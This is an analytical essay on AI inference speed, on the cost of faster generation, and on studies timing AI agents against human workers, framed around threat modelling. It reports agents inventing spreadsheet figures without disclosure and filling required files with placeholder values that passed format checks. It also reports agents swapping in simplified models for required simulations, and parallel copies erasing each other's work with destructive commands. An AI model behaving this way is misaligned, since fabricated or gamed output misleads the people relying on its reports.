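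Ege Erdil had already objected to comparisons of this kind in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post written when GPT-4 was among the leading models. The chips that run language models have a clock that ticks about a billion times a second, but almost nothing useful happens in one tick. On the A100, a widely used AI chip, fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. A language model consists largely of matrix multiplications, which combine tables of numbers. The smallest multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds on an A100, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.

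A typical large model has around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that have to happen in order. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds, so the model can produce about 50 tokens a second in sequence. Each token takes about 20 million clock cycles. By the usual conversion, 50 tokens a second is 2,250 words a minute, or over seven times Steinhardt's reading rate. Erdil's description of this as not far from human reading speed is therefore too modest, though the ratio is still far below 10,000.

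The figure of fifty tokens a second assumes that the operator wants to use the chip efficiently, and it isn't a physical limit. At 4.5 microseconds a step, the same 200 steps would take under a millisecond. That would allow about 1,100 tokens a second if the operator could split the work into pieces that small and ignore the cost and the time spent moving data between chips. One engineer in the discussion under the post imagined hardware with a separate multiplying circuit for each of a model's 175 billion connections. He estimated that it would run about a million times as fast as a brain and need 310,000 times as much silicon as a top-end chip of the period. He said nobody would build it, because slower machines that share their circuits earn far more per dollar.

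Other defenders of the hardware comparison point to energy. One commenter estimated that a desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and a brain about 0.01. If somebody found a way to run the brain's own method of thinking on silicon, there would be a lot of room to run it faster. That seems right, but it is hypothetical, and language models don't work by simulating each firing of a neuron. So the figure of 10,000 is a poor guide to how fast a present-day agent will get through a cyberattack or a research task.

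Erdil also makes a stronger claim, that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He cites an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. A leading model needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations per token, so hardware running at the brain's estimated rate could produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He prefers to compare total computation rather than the speed of a single chain of thought.

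This part of the argument is weaker. The 10¹⁵ figure is an estimate of the computation needed to imitate the brain's internal workings, and as one reply to the post points out, there may be ways to get the same results with far less. Total computation is also the wrong measure for threat models that depend on response time, because it determines how many copies someone can run, not how soon any one chain of steps finishes.

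In another reply, a commenter proposed a simpler test, which is to compare times only on tasks that both a model and a person can do. By that test, the commenter wrote, models were already 10 to 100 times as fast as people and much cheaper. Erdil answered that by the same logic a pocket calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. He argued that greater speed usually means lower quality or less breadth, so it makes more sense to say that GPT-4 thinks faster than GPT-3.5, which writes more quickly but fails at more of the hard problems. The commenter replied that the comparison should use the harder tasks among those that both can do, and that comparisons of research speed should wait until AI systems can do research on their own.

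The commenter's definition is better because it is close to the raw time ratio and doesn't need a theory of what thinking is. But the commenter gave no task timings to support the figure of 10 to 100, and AI's speed advantage can shrink as tasks get harder. On an ordinary computer, the chess programs of 1997 needed far more time per move to match the best players. A language model that has to try many approaches before one works could lose its advantage in the same way. METR's rough figure of "several times faster" is below the commenter's range.

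## What more speed costs

The company that runs a model has some control over how fast the model generates output. It can make each copy faster, but then it has to run fewer copies, accept lower total output or spend more money. A threat model that combines the fastest recorded speed with the largest number of copies usually describes a system that nobody could run.

### Why one copy has a speed limit

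A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that its developer sets during training. To write each token, a chip has to fetch weights from memory and calculate with them, and it can't begin the next token until it has finished. Each copy of the model also has a working memory, called the KV cache, of the text it has read and written so far, and the chip has to fetch that for each token too.

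With large models, the fetching usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The speed limit therefore depends mainly on memory bandwidth, which is how much data a chip can move from its memory to its processors each second:

s = B / D

Here s is the speed of each copy in tokens per second, B is the bandwidth and D is the data the chip reads to produce one token for each copy it serves. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has about 90 gigabytes of memory and moves about 3,600 gigabytes a second. If the memory is full and the chip has to read all of it each time, each read takes 25 milliseconds, so no copy can write more than 40 tokens a second.

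Operators get more out of each reading by serving several copies together. The number of copies that share one pass through the weights is the batch size. If P is the size of the weights, b the batch size and c the working memory of one copy, then

D = P + b × c

In a small batch, the weights make up nearly all of D, so adding another copy barely slows the others. As the batch grows, the working memories come to make up most of D, and each added copy slows down the rest. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) compares the operator's choice between large and small batches to the choice between running a bus and a Ferrari.

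An operator can also split the model across chips. If ten chips each hold a tenth of every layer, they read their shares at the same time and B becomes ten times as large. But the chips have to exchange results after each layer. Cerebras (2026) explains that every extra chip makes this exchange slower and leaves each chip less calculation to do, so beyond some point adding chips slows the model down. The problem is real, though Cerebras has an interest in stressing it because it sells a rival design.

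### A thousand hypothetical chips

The compute forecast for AI 2027, written by Romeo Dean in April 2025, works through the trade-off for a chip that he expected a leading AI company to design for itself by 2027. The chip would cost $600,000, have 17.8 terabytes of memory and move 720 terabytes a second, the same as 200 H100s. The example model has ten trillion weights of half a byte each, or five terabytes in total.

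In Dean's slow arrangement, every chip holds a whole model. After he sets some memory aside, 11 terabytes remain, enough for the working memories of 440 copies at 25 gigabytes each. To produce one token for every copy, the chip reads the 5-terabyte model and all 11 terabytes of working memory, or 16 terabytes in total. It reads 720 terabytes a second, so each copy produces 45 tokens a second. A thousand chips run 440,000 copies at that speed.

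In the fast arrangement, ten chips share one model and serve only ten copies. Together they move 7,200 terabytes a second and read about 5.3 terabytes each round, so each copy produces about 1,350 tokens a second. Arranged this way, the thousand chips run 1,000 copies.

Each copy runs 30 times as fast, with a factor of ten from using ten chips and a factor of three from reading a third as much data. But total output falls about 15-fold, from 19.8 million tokens a second to 1.35 million, because each reading of the weights now serves ten copies instead of 440.

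The same formula gives arrangements in between. The middle row of this table has groups of four chips, each serving 300 copies.

| Chips per model | Copies on 1,000 chips | Tokens a second, each | Total tokens a second | Chip cost per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million | $1,400 |
| 4 | 75,000 | 230 | 17.3 million | $8,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million | $600,000 |

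In this example, raising the speed from 45 tokens a second to 230 reduces total output by only 13 per cent, but raising it further to 1,350 cuts the remaining output by 92 per cent.

The fast figure is also the least certain. Dean's model has 250 layers, so at 1,350 tokens a second the chips have about three microseconds for each layer, including the time to exchange results. By Ege Erdil's figures, the smallest matrix multiplication alone takes 4.5 microseconds on an A100. Dean assumes that the links between the ten chips cause no delay. He says his curves don't fully account for communication, though he doubts that it would change them much.

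The number of copies depends on two assumptions about working memory. In the standard design, a model stores two sets of numbers per layer for every token. With Dean's 250 layers, 50,000 numbers in each set and 20,000 tokens of text, that comes to 500 billion numbers, or 250 gigabytes at half a byte each. His figure of 25 gigabytes therefore requires a design that stores a tenth as much. That seems achievable. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) quotes the Chinese developer DeepSeek as reporting a tenfold reduction between two of its models for texts of a million tokens.

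The other assumption is that each copy holds 20,000 tokens, about 15,000 words, in its working memory. An agent partway through a long job may need to hold far more. At a million tokens, even the compressed working memory would take 1.25 terabytes per copy, and each chip would have room for eight copies instead of 440. The thousand chips would then run about 8,000 copies at roughly the slow speed.

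In the scenario, Dean assumes the company gets more chips each quarter and shrinks its model as its researchers find ways to get the same ability from fewer weights.

| Quarter of 2027 | Chips | Weights | Copies | Tokens a second, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | 10 trillion | 300,000 | 230 |
| Second | 6,000 | 10 trillion | 400,000 | 290 |
| Third | 8,000 | 5 trillion | 500,000 | 360 |
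| Fourth | 10,000 | 2 trillion | 600,000 | 430 |

The forecast's summary puts the end of the year at about a million copies running at 500 words, or about 670 tokens, a second. Both numbers are higher than those in the last row, so a trade-off between copies and speed can't explain the difference. The summary's total output is 2.6 times as large. Part of the gap may arise because the quarterly figures are averages, while the summary describes the end of the year. A scenario that relies on AI 2027 should specify which set of figures it uses. Both sets assume that the company devotes 6 per cent of its computing power to running AI researchers, a share that Dean calls a best guess.

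### Steinhardt's 125 times

Jacob Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 includes a general rule for the same trade. An operator can make a model k² times faster by replacing k³ ordinary copies with one fast copy, which cuts total output by a factor of k. With k = 5, each fast copy runs 25 times faster and uses the hardware of 125 ordinary copies, and total output falls to a fifth. Steinhardt's median model writes at five times human speed, so the fast version writes at 125 times human speed, or about 1,040 tokens a second on his scale.

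Splitting each large multiplication into blocks and giving each block to a different chip can make a model run faster. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, Steinhardt calculates that 576 A100 chips could share the main multiplication. These chips fill 72 machines, so the speed would in principle rise 72-fold, but he lowers the estimate to about 30-fold to allow for overheads.

The rule is only an approximation, and it doesn't match Dean's example. A 30-fold gain in speed should cut output by a factor of 5.5, but in the example it cuts output by a factor of 15. A fivefold gain should cut output by more than half, but in the example it cuts output by 13 per cent. The loss of output for a given gain in speed depends on the hardware and the initial batch size. Steinhardt's comparison of chips suggests that the method may work less well on newer ones. His index of the top speed it allows falls from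 87 million for the later A100 to 7.2 million for the H100, because arithmetic capacity increased much more than bandwidth between the two chips.

Steinhardt also forecasts that the computing power used to train a leading model in 2030 could instead run it for 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range of 400,000 to ten million years. He starts from GPT-3. Its training took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and each token it writes takes 3.5 × 10¹¹, so the same computing power could produce about 900 billion tokens. At 500 tokens a minute, that is about 3,400 years of thinking without a break. He then scales this up to the computing power he expects developers to use for training in 2030, allowing for a shortage of training text.

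This is a quantity of labour, like the person-hours in a building contract, and doesn't determine when the work will be finished. If the training run lasted 1.2 years, the same chips can do 1.5 million years of work per year, so 1.8 million years of work will take them another 1.2 years. The finishing date would be the same whether they ran 1.5 million copies at human speed or 300,000 at five times human speed.

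Steinhardt nevertheless writes that 1.8 million copies at five times human speed would each finish a year's work in 2.4 months. They would, but they need six times as many chips as that training run used. He adds that a fifth as many copies at 125 times human speed could each do a year's work in three days. That takes the same total chip time in one twenty-fifth of the period, so it requires 25 times as many chips as the 1.8 million copies do. On the hardware that ran the 1.8 million copies, his rule allows only 14,400 copies at 125 times human speed, though they would still be formidable.

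### Fast modes and their prices

Customers can now buy extra speed. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, then its leading model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded the launch price as $150 per million tokens written, against $25 at standard speed. Kan and colleagues describe it as 2.5 times the speed for six times the price.

Buyers didn't always get the full 2.5-times speedup. Xie and colleagues found that standard Opus 4.6 wrote about 40 tokens a second. Fast mode at first exceeded 100 but later slowed to about 70, or 1.75 times the standard speed. Even so, 80 per cent of their firm's AI spending in April 2026 went to fast mode, and many of its engineers refused to move to the newer Opus 4.7 because it had no fast mode at the time.

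The premium has since fallen. According to WaveSpeedAI, which sells access to AI models, fast mode cost six times the standard rate on Opus 4.7 and twice the standard rate on Opus 4.8. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Fast mode* listed Opus 5.5 at $40 per million output tokens.

| Model and mode | Price per million output tokens | Advertised speed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast (February 2026) | $150 | 2.5 times standard |
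| Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, fast | $50 | up to 2.5 times standard |
| Claude Opus 5.5, fast | $40 | up to 2.5 times standard |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast | $80 | up to 2.5 times standard |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fast | $40 | up to 2.5 times standard |
| GPT-6 Astra, fast | $100 | up to 2.5 times standard |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | none announced | up to 14 times standard |

The Fable price comes from Anthropic's guide to its coding tool. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* guarantees more than 80 tokens a second 99 per cent of the time. CloudZero, a firm that tracks computing costs, puts the Astra price at exactly twice the standard rate.

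These prices only roughly reflect what speed costs the operator. Under Steinhardt's rule, making a model 2.5 times faster should raise the cost of each token by a factor of about 1.6. A price of twice the standard rate is close to that, but six times the standard rate is far above it. Xie and colleagues believe that fast Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most profitable product. An AI company that runs agents for its own research pays the operating cost, while a criminal who rents a model pays the price charged to customers, unless the account is stolen.

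Anthropic says that fast mode runs the same model with the same abilities, and that it speeds up token generation but doesn't shorten the delay before the first token. Its guide recommends fast mode when a person is waiting, as in debugging, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks. Many of the agents that worry threat modellers would be doing long autonomous tasks, so the premium speeds are a poor default for them.

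Operators can also get several tokens from each reading of the weights. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model keeps the predictions up to the first wrong one, which it replaces with its own token. If it keeps three predictions on average, it produces four tokens per reading. The speedup is less than fourfold because the small model takes time to run. The gain is larger for predictable text, such as routine code, and shrinks when batches are so full that arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Speculative decoding doesn't change the quality of the large model's output if it is implemented correctly.

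### Chips the size of a wafer

A more radical way to raise speed is to change the chip. Manufacturers usually print many chips on a disc of silicon called a wafer and cut them apart, but Cerebras leaves the wafer whole. Its WSE-3 has 900,000 small processors with memory beside them, and that memory can deliver 21,000 terabytes a second, nearly 6,000 times the bandwidth of an H100.

But the wafer holds only 44 gigabytes, compared with the 288 that Xie and colleagues give for a current conventional chip. A model with a trillion weights of half a byte each would need 12 wafers just to store them. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for a one-wafer system, including a supporting computer, cost about $450,000, so parts for 12 would cost over $5 million. Dean's ten-trillion-weight model would need 114 wafers and about $51 million in parts.

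Cerebras gives each wafer a different set of layers, and every token passes through the wafers in order. Little data has to travel between wafers, which suits the design because a wafer's outside connections are slow. But one copy can use only one wafer at a time, so the operator needs many copies at different stages to keep the rest busy. A wafer system is therefore an expensive way to run a single very fast agent.

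In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would run on these wafers at up to 750 tokens a second, or up to 14 times its standard speed. The two figures imply a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. On Steinhardt's scale, 750 tokens a second is 90 times the speed of human thought. Cerebras says the model has the same weights, precision and reasoning settings as the ordinary version. By contrast, Kan and colleagues describe an earlier OpenAI model on Cerebras chips, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, as a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one.

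Whole tasks sped up much less than the writing did. Cerebras reports that Ultrafast finished a sample of professional tasks from GDPval 5.6 times faster than the standard service, and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic problems, 6.9 times faster. These are the seller's own results. If the writing ran 14 times faster on the GDPval tasks, about 12 per cent of the original time must have gone on things the wafers couldn't speed up, such as waiting for tools.

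Developers sell the largest models at moderately higher speeds, but not at the highest. They rarely publish model sizes, so price is the best available clue to which models are largest. Anthropic's *快速模式*, the Chinese version of its page on fast mode, lists Mythos 5.2 as a supported model, and Kan and colleagues put the price per token of an earlier Mythos model at five times that of Opus. GPT-6 Astra also has a fast mode. OpenAI announced the 14-fold speed only for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship before Astra, and only for selected customers. The fastest large model with downloadable weights was Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights and ran at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras wafers in May 2026, according to VentureBeat.

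### Faster from here?

Better chips will allow higher speeds, but operators may use the improvement for something other than speed. In Dean's projections, the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's chips rises sevenfold, from 3.6 terabytes a second in the H100 to 25.6 in a chip expected in 2027 or 2028. Memory capacity grows 11-fold over the same period, from 90 gigabytes to a terabyte. If an operator filled the new memory with larger models or more copies, the limit on each copy would fall from 40 tokens a second to 26.

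Newer hardware nevertheless keeps more of its output at high speed. Xie and colleagues compared the H100 with Nvidia's GB300 system, which links 72 chips closely. The new system's output was 20 times the H100's when each user got 40 tokens a second, and 100 times the H100's at 120 tokens a second. Tripling the speed therefore leaves the new system with a much larger share of its original output.

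Changes in model size could make higher speeds easier or harder to reach. Dean expects the most capable model to shrink to a fifth of its size within 2027, but that depends on AI systems speeding up the research that shrinks it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, which reduces what a chip has to read for a single copy. The reduction is smaller in a large batch, where different copies use different weights. V4-Pro is also larger than its predecessor, which had 671 billion weights and used 37 billion of them per token.

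Longer reasoning can cancel out any gain in speed, although newer models don't always write more. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 with fewer tokens. The amount of text in a token can also change between models. Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 splits the same text into up to 35 per cent more tokens than Opus 4.6, so 100 of the new tokens may hold only as much text as 74 of the old ones.

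Physics would allow AI models to run much faster than they do now. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern takes a program that a model on Cerebras hardware wrote in 1.5 seconds and suggests that enough money and engineering might cut the time to ten milliseconds. The steps include removing layers from the model, compressing its reasoning and building its weights permanently into a chip. Gwern doesn't estimate the gain from each step separately, and several steps would change the model and probably make it less capable. Gwern also doubts that anyone will need complicated programs in milliseconds. For threat models, Gwern's more relevant point is that a less intelligent opponent can win a conflict if it always moves first.

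Nearer-term plans are more modest. Cerebras and Gimlet Labs, a start-up, aim for 3,000 tokens a second by combining wafers with ordinary chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *Cerebras Teams Up With Gimlet Labs For AI Inference Cloud*. The companies haven't said which models are meant to reach that speed.

The standard speed of leading models has hardly risen in three years. OpenAI's GPT-4 of November 2023 wrote between 20 and 50 tokens a second, and in 2026 Opus 4.6 wrote about 40 and GPT-5.6 Sol about 54. Developers have mostly used better hardware to run larger models and serve more users, and they charge extra for speed. Unless that changes, a scenario set in the next year or two should have very large numbers of agents running at roughly 40 to 100 tokens a second, and a much smaller number running near 1,000, where the operator has a reason to pay for the speed.

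## Timing AI on code, office work and literature

Few researchers have timed people and an AI system on the same task. Those who have report that the AI was anywhere from barely faster to about 1,000 times faster, and much of that spread comes from how they set up the comparison.

### Running a fair comparison

The human and the AI should start from the same inputs. If an engineer spends two days finding out what a client wants and an agent then receives the finished specification, the comparison credits the agent with two days of work it never did. Timing should start for each side when the instructions arrive and include the time spent reading them.

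Agents and people also stop for different reasons. A freelancer stops when the client is likely to accept the work, while an agent may stop because it has given up or hit a limit. Quick failures can therefore make an agent look faster than it is. Suppose ten tasks each take a person an hour, and an agent completes five of them in 12 minutes each and abandons the other five after two minutes each. Averaged over all ten tasks, the agent takes seven minutes and appears 8.6 times as fast as the person, but it is only 5 times as fast on the tasks it completed.

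Counting only the tasks that both the agent and the humans completed removes this error. The ratio then describes only work that the agent can already do, so it should be reported with a success rate. The same judges should mark both sets of results, preferably without knowing which came from a machine. A published timing should also give the number of copies that ran at once, the model's speed setting, and any time people spent preparing the task or helping.

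### Office and computer work

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) came close to this design. It used 16 computer tasks from data analysis, engineering, routine computation, writing and design, such as matching invoices, copying figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet, writing a job description and designing a company's web page. For each task the researchers hired three freelancers with relevant experience, 48 in all, and recorded their screens, clicks and keystrokes.

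Four agents attempted the same 16 tasks. Two were commercial products, ChatGPT Agent and Manus. The other two used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, one with GPT-4o as its model and the other with Claude Sonnet 4. Programs checked all results at several points in each task.

The agents took 88.6 per cent less time than the freelancers overall, and 88.3 per cent less on tasks that both completed. The second figure corresponds to a raw time ratio of about 8.5. Because the two percentages are so close, early failures can't have inflated the agents' overall speed advantage much.

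The paper also describes the agents as "88.3–96.6% faster", but 96.6 per cent is the reduction in the number of actions. Mistaking it for a reduction in time would make the agents seem 29 times as fast as people. The action counts aren't very comparable, since an agent can type a whole file in one action while the recordings split a person's typing into short phrases.

The figure of 8.5 is less precise than it looks. ChatGPT Agent and Manus showed times only to the nearest minute, so each of their runs could be off by up to 60 seconds. Averaging the percentage of time saved also obscures how much the speedup varies between tasks. Savings of 80 and 95 per cent are speedups of 5 and 20 times, but their average, 87.5 per cent, is a speedup of 8.

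Much of the agents' speed came from writing programs for nearly everything, including slides and logos. The freelancers mostly worked by hand in applications such as Excel, PowerPoint and the design tool Figma. A script can clean 10,000 rows of data in seconds, and a freelancer who wrote the same script would also beat one who edited the spreadsheet by hand. A single multiplier for "thinking speed" would therefore describe this advantage poorly.

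The agents' work was much worse than the freelancers', averaging 47.3 per cent on the automated checks against 84.6 per cent. Manus, the best of the four agents, averaged 53 per cent. The gap was widest in engineering (25 per cent against 91.7), partly because the agents had trouble setting up software and starting servers. It was narrowest in routine computation (49.3 per cent against 71.5).

Some failures looked like finished work. One agent couldn't read the scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Another had trouble extracting figures from company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for other copies instead. Inventing an entry is quicker than reading a bill, so counting fabricated work as complete would overstate the agent's speed as well as its ability.

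Wang and colleagues let the freelancers use whatever tools they liked, and about a quarter used AI. The baseline is therefore people working as they normally would in 2025. Those who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3 per cent faster than those who didn't use it. Those who handed over the whole task were 17.7 per cent slower, partly because they had to check and debug the results. Going by the paper's percentages, the slowdown figure comes from only about three people.

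The researchers also tried dividing the work on one data analysis task, which Manus had failed because it couldn't find its way through the file system. When a person collected the files first, Manus finished the analysis in 68.7 per cent less time than a person working alone. That is a ratio of about 3.2, well below 8.5, but this time the answer was correct.

### Building engineering

The ratios are far higher in *Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which compares agents with building engineers. Its pilot used eight tasks from projects that engineers had finished, such as forecasting how many people will occupy a building or planning when it should draw electricity. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted the tasks, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Over 143 graded runs, the agents took an average of nine minutes and a median of four. The engineers reported spending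 between eight and 160 hours on each task.

If each run took about the average time, the raw time ratio ranges from about 50 for the smallest project to about 1,000 for the largest. The agents' work was also much closer in quality to the humans' than in the freelancing study. The agents averaged 78 out of 100 and the engineers 84, and the agents matched or beat the engineer on three of the eight tasks. The agents met every pass mark in 79 per cent of runs. The engineers did so on all the tasks, but only because Jiang and colleagues excluded any task where the engineer's own result didn't pass.

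However, the engineers and the agents started with different information. The engineers had worked on real projects, and their reported hours may well include deciding what to produce, trying methods that failed and dealing with poor data. The agents received a complete specification that listed the inputs, required files and marking scheme. On the seven tasks that allowed the comparison, the agents' average score fell from 75 to 27 and their success rate from 76 per cent to 5 per cent when they received the engineer's original request instead.

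Many of these failures concerned the format of the output. On one task, all nine runs by Claude models retrieved the right weather data but failed because the output lacked columns of coordinates, which nobody had asked for. A colleague could have added the columns in a minute, so 5 per cent understates how useful the work was. But an automated check, or another program that needed the file, would have rejected it.

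The engineers took a median of 65 minutes to write a full specification, with an AI reviewer asking questions. Adding that to a nine-minute run gives 74 minutes and lowers the ratios to about 6.5 for the eight-hour project and 130 for the 160-hour one. An ordinary client might need longer than 65 minutes, because these engineers had already done the work and knew what a good result looked like. But the time could also be shorter, because 30 per cent of the reviewer's questions were about the marking scheme, which an ordinary client might not need in such detail.

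Run time also varied widely by model, from an average of 2.5 minutes for GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of OpenAI's three models, to 18.4 minutes for Claude Opus 5.5. Luna had the lowest success rate, at 62 per cent, but slower models weren't always more successful. Opus passed 78 per cent of the time, while the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 14.5 minutes and passed 88 per cent of the time.

Some of the short times probably reflect skipped work. One task required EnergyPlus, a program that simulates a building's energy use. GPT agents replaced the simulations with simpler models of their own. Claude agents searched the computer, found an installed copy of EnergyPlus, and scored 100 on every run that included a full specification. In nine runs of the weather task, agents collected no data and filled the required files with placeholder values. The files passed the format checks, and each run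 scored 50. Jiang and colleagues plan to repeat the affected runs with the tools set up properly.

The pilot had only eight tasks and one engineer's reported hours for each, so it doesn't establish how much faster agents are at building engineering. The results suggest that agents can finish in minutes some well-specified projects that took people days, but the figure of 1,000 depends heavily on what the engineer did during those 160 hours.

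### Code against the clock

In 2024, METR's RE-Bench compared the scores of people and AI agents given equal time on machine-learning problems. Agents led when time was short because they made quick early gains, but then they levelled off. People started slowly but kept improving, so they led when time was long.

No single speed ratio can describe that result. If an agent reaches a modest score in 20 minutes and a person needs two hours, the agent is six times as fast at that score. At some higher score they take equally long, and above the agent's best score there is no ratio. A claim that an agent is six times as fast is incomplete without the score it applies to.

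RE-Bench is now mainly of historical interest. Jiang and colleagues cite evaluations from early 2026 in which agents completed about half of software tasks that take skilled engineers around 12 hours. People probably now overtake agents only on much longer tasks, although few newer studies time both on the same coding tasks. Much of the recent evidence comes from large projects where the AI time was recorded but the human time was estimated.

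### The port of Bun

The best documented of these projects is a rewrite of Bun, a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. The work began on 3 May 2026, and Sumner merged the new version into Bun's main code 11 days later, on 14 May. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

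Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. He has experience with this kind of work because he ported another tool to Zig when he started Bun, but nobody timed a team of three doing this port.

The project's speed-up up to the merge was 33 times, which is one year divided by 11 days. This figure combines the speed of each copy with the number of copies and the hours they worked. Sumner used about 50 automated workflows in that time. At the peak, four ran at once with 16 copies each, for a total of 64.

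The effect of each factor can be estimated. Three engineers each working 2,000 hours a year would put in 6,000 hours. A calendar year has 8,760 hours, so software that runs day and night works 4.4 times as many hours as an engineer. If all 64 copies had run for the full 264 hours, they would have worked about 16,900 hours, nearly three times the engineers' total. Each copy would then have worked at about a third of an engineer's pace.

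That estimate is probably too low, because 64 was the peak number of copies. Another estimate uses the 690 million tokens that the copies wrote. At 50 tokens a second, close to the standard speed of leading models in 2026, one copy would need about 3,800 hours to write that much. This corresponds to an average of 14.5 copies writing continuously, each working at 1.6 times an engineer's pace.

| Part of the speed-up | If 64 copies ran throughout | Counting only writing time, at 50 tokens a second |
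|---|---|---|
| More workers than the three engineers | 21 | 4.8 |
| Working day and night | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Speed of each copy compared with an engineer | 0.36 | 1.6 |
| All three multiplied | 33 | 33 |

The right-hand column leaves out the time that copies spent reading and waiting for other programs, so 1.6 is probably too high unless the model wrote faster than 50 tokens a second. At 100 tokens a second, the figure would be 3.1. Under any of these assumptions, most of the 33-fold speedup comes from running many copies around the clock. A threat modeller who took the port as evidence that one agent programs 33 times as fast as a person would greatly overestimate the agent's speed.

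The job was also unusually well suited to many copies working at once. Sumner could hand out the files separately, and Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks that worked for either language. Even so, the copies got in each other's way. Early on, some used commands that set aside or erased unfinished changes, including other copies' work. Sumner stopped them, banned the commands, and split the work among four separate working folders. Later, one slow search froze the machine's disk for minutes.

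Writing the code took about two of the 11 days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and fixing the errors that stopped it from compiling took about 12 more hours. At the peak, the copies wrote 1,300 lines a minute, or about 20 lines each, but none of this code worked yet. Most of the remaining eight days or so was spent getting the program to run, passing the tests on six combinations of operating system and processor, and cleaning up the code.

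One engineer, Sumner, supervised all this. He spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude, and for most of the 11 days he read the output, looked for problems and changed the instructions. If he worked 12 hours a day, the port took 132 hours of human labour against an estimated 6,000, a 45-fold saving in labour rather than in calendar time.

All the tests passed before the merge, and two other copies had reviewed each piece of code. Users and developers still found 19 bugs that the rewrite had introduced, all of which the team has since fixed. The rewrite also fixed 128 bugs in the old version.

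On 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, the Rust version was still available only as a preview, although Anthropic's coding tool had been using it since June. A team of human engineers would presumably have needed a trial period too. Adding eight weeks to both times gives 60 weeks for the humans and about nine and a half for the AI, which reduces the speed-up from 33 times to about 6.

### Reading the medical literature

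Medical researchers have timed AI on systematic reviews, which combine all the studies on a question. Reviewers search databases, screen titles and abstracts, read the promising papers in full, extract their data, judge how reliable each study is, and write up the result. A review often takes more than a year.

In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, ChatGPT took 26.6 seconds to extract the data from each paper. With a person reviewing its output, the total was just under 14 minutes, which was 22 minutes faster than the roughly 36 minutes needed to do it by hand. ChatGPT was therefore about 81 times faster than a person on its own, but 2.6 times faster once the review is included.

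Human and machine extractions agreed on about 91 per cent of items in one review and 89 per cent in another. These rates don't measure accuracy, since either side can be wrong, but somebody had to decide which was right for around one item in ten. The same paper cites an earlier study in which ChatGPT took 17 seconds and a reviewer 77 minutes, a ratio of about 270. That is more than three times as high, mainly because the reviewer took twice as long.

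A randomised trial found a much smaller benefit. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, people extracted data from papers on emerging infectious diseases with and without a model's help. They took an average of 27.5 minutes with help and 34.5 without, a ratio of 1.25. The plausible range ran from a saving of about 17 minutes to a small loss of time, so the trial doesn't establish that the model saved any time. Every extraction was accurate in both conditions, but there were only 20.

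The large ratios come from timing the model alone, while the small ones come from timing a person who uses it and remains responsible for the answer. That person's checking is hard to skip when errors are common. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues compared the research tool Elicit with a human reviewer in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*. Elicit's extraction matched the reviewer's in 20.7 per cent of cases, contained more information in 29.3 per cent, and matched only partly or deviated in the other half. The researchers conclude that a person may need to double-check the data.

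Screening articles is faster still, because the model reads only a title and abstract and gives a short answer. In *Artificial intelligence for the science of evidence synthesis*, four models took 1.2 to 6 seconds per article. They would be 5 to 25 times faster than a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each. In one of the groups tested, the models wrongly kept fewer than 4 per cent of irrelevant articles.

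Fast AI screening can still leave people with more work to do. GPT-4o took 3.5 seconds per article in *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, a review of treatments for a bone disease. At that speed it could screen the 294 records in about 17 minutes. But it judged 52 reports eligible after full-text screening, whereas manual screening kept 18. Someone would have to read and reject the extra reports. People also had to work out which reports described the same trial.

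### Twelve reviews in two days

The otto-SR system uses language models to screen papers and extract their data. Its developers used it to reproduce and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous systematic reviews. The 2026 conference abstract *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that this took two days and represented about 12 work-years of traditional reviewing.

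Twelve work-years of 2,000 hours each come to 24,000 hours, which is 500 times the system's 48 hours. As with Bun, the human time is an estimate. It appears to be based on a round figure of one work-year per review, which would include tasks that otto-SR didn't perform, because the original authors had already chosen the questions and decided which kinds of study to include. If the system processed many papers at once, as software for bulk screening usually does, the ratio of 500 also includes the effect of running copies.

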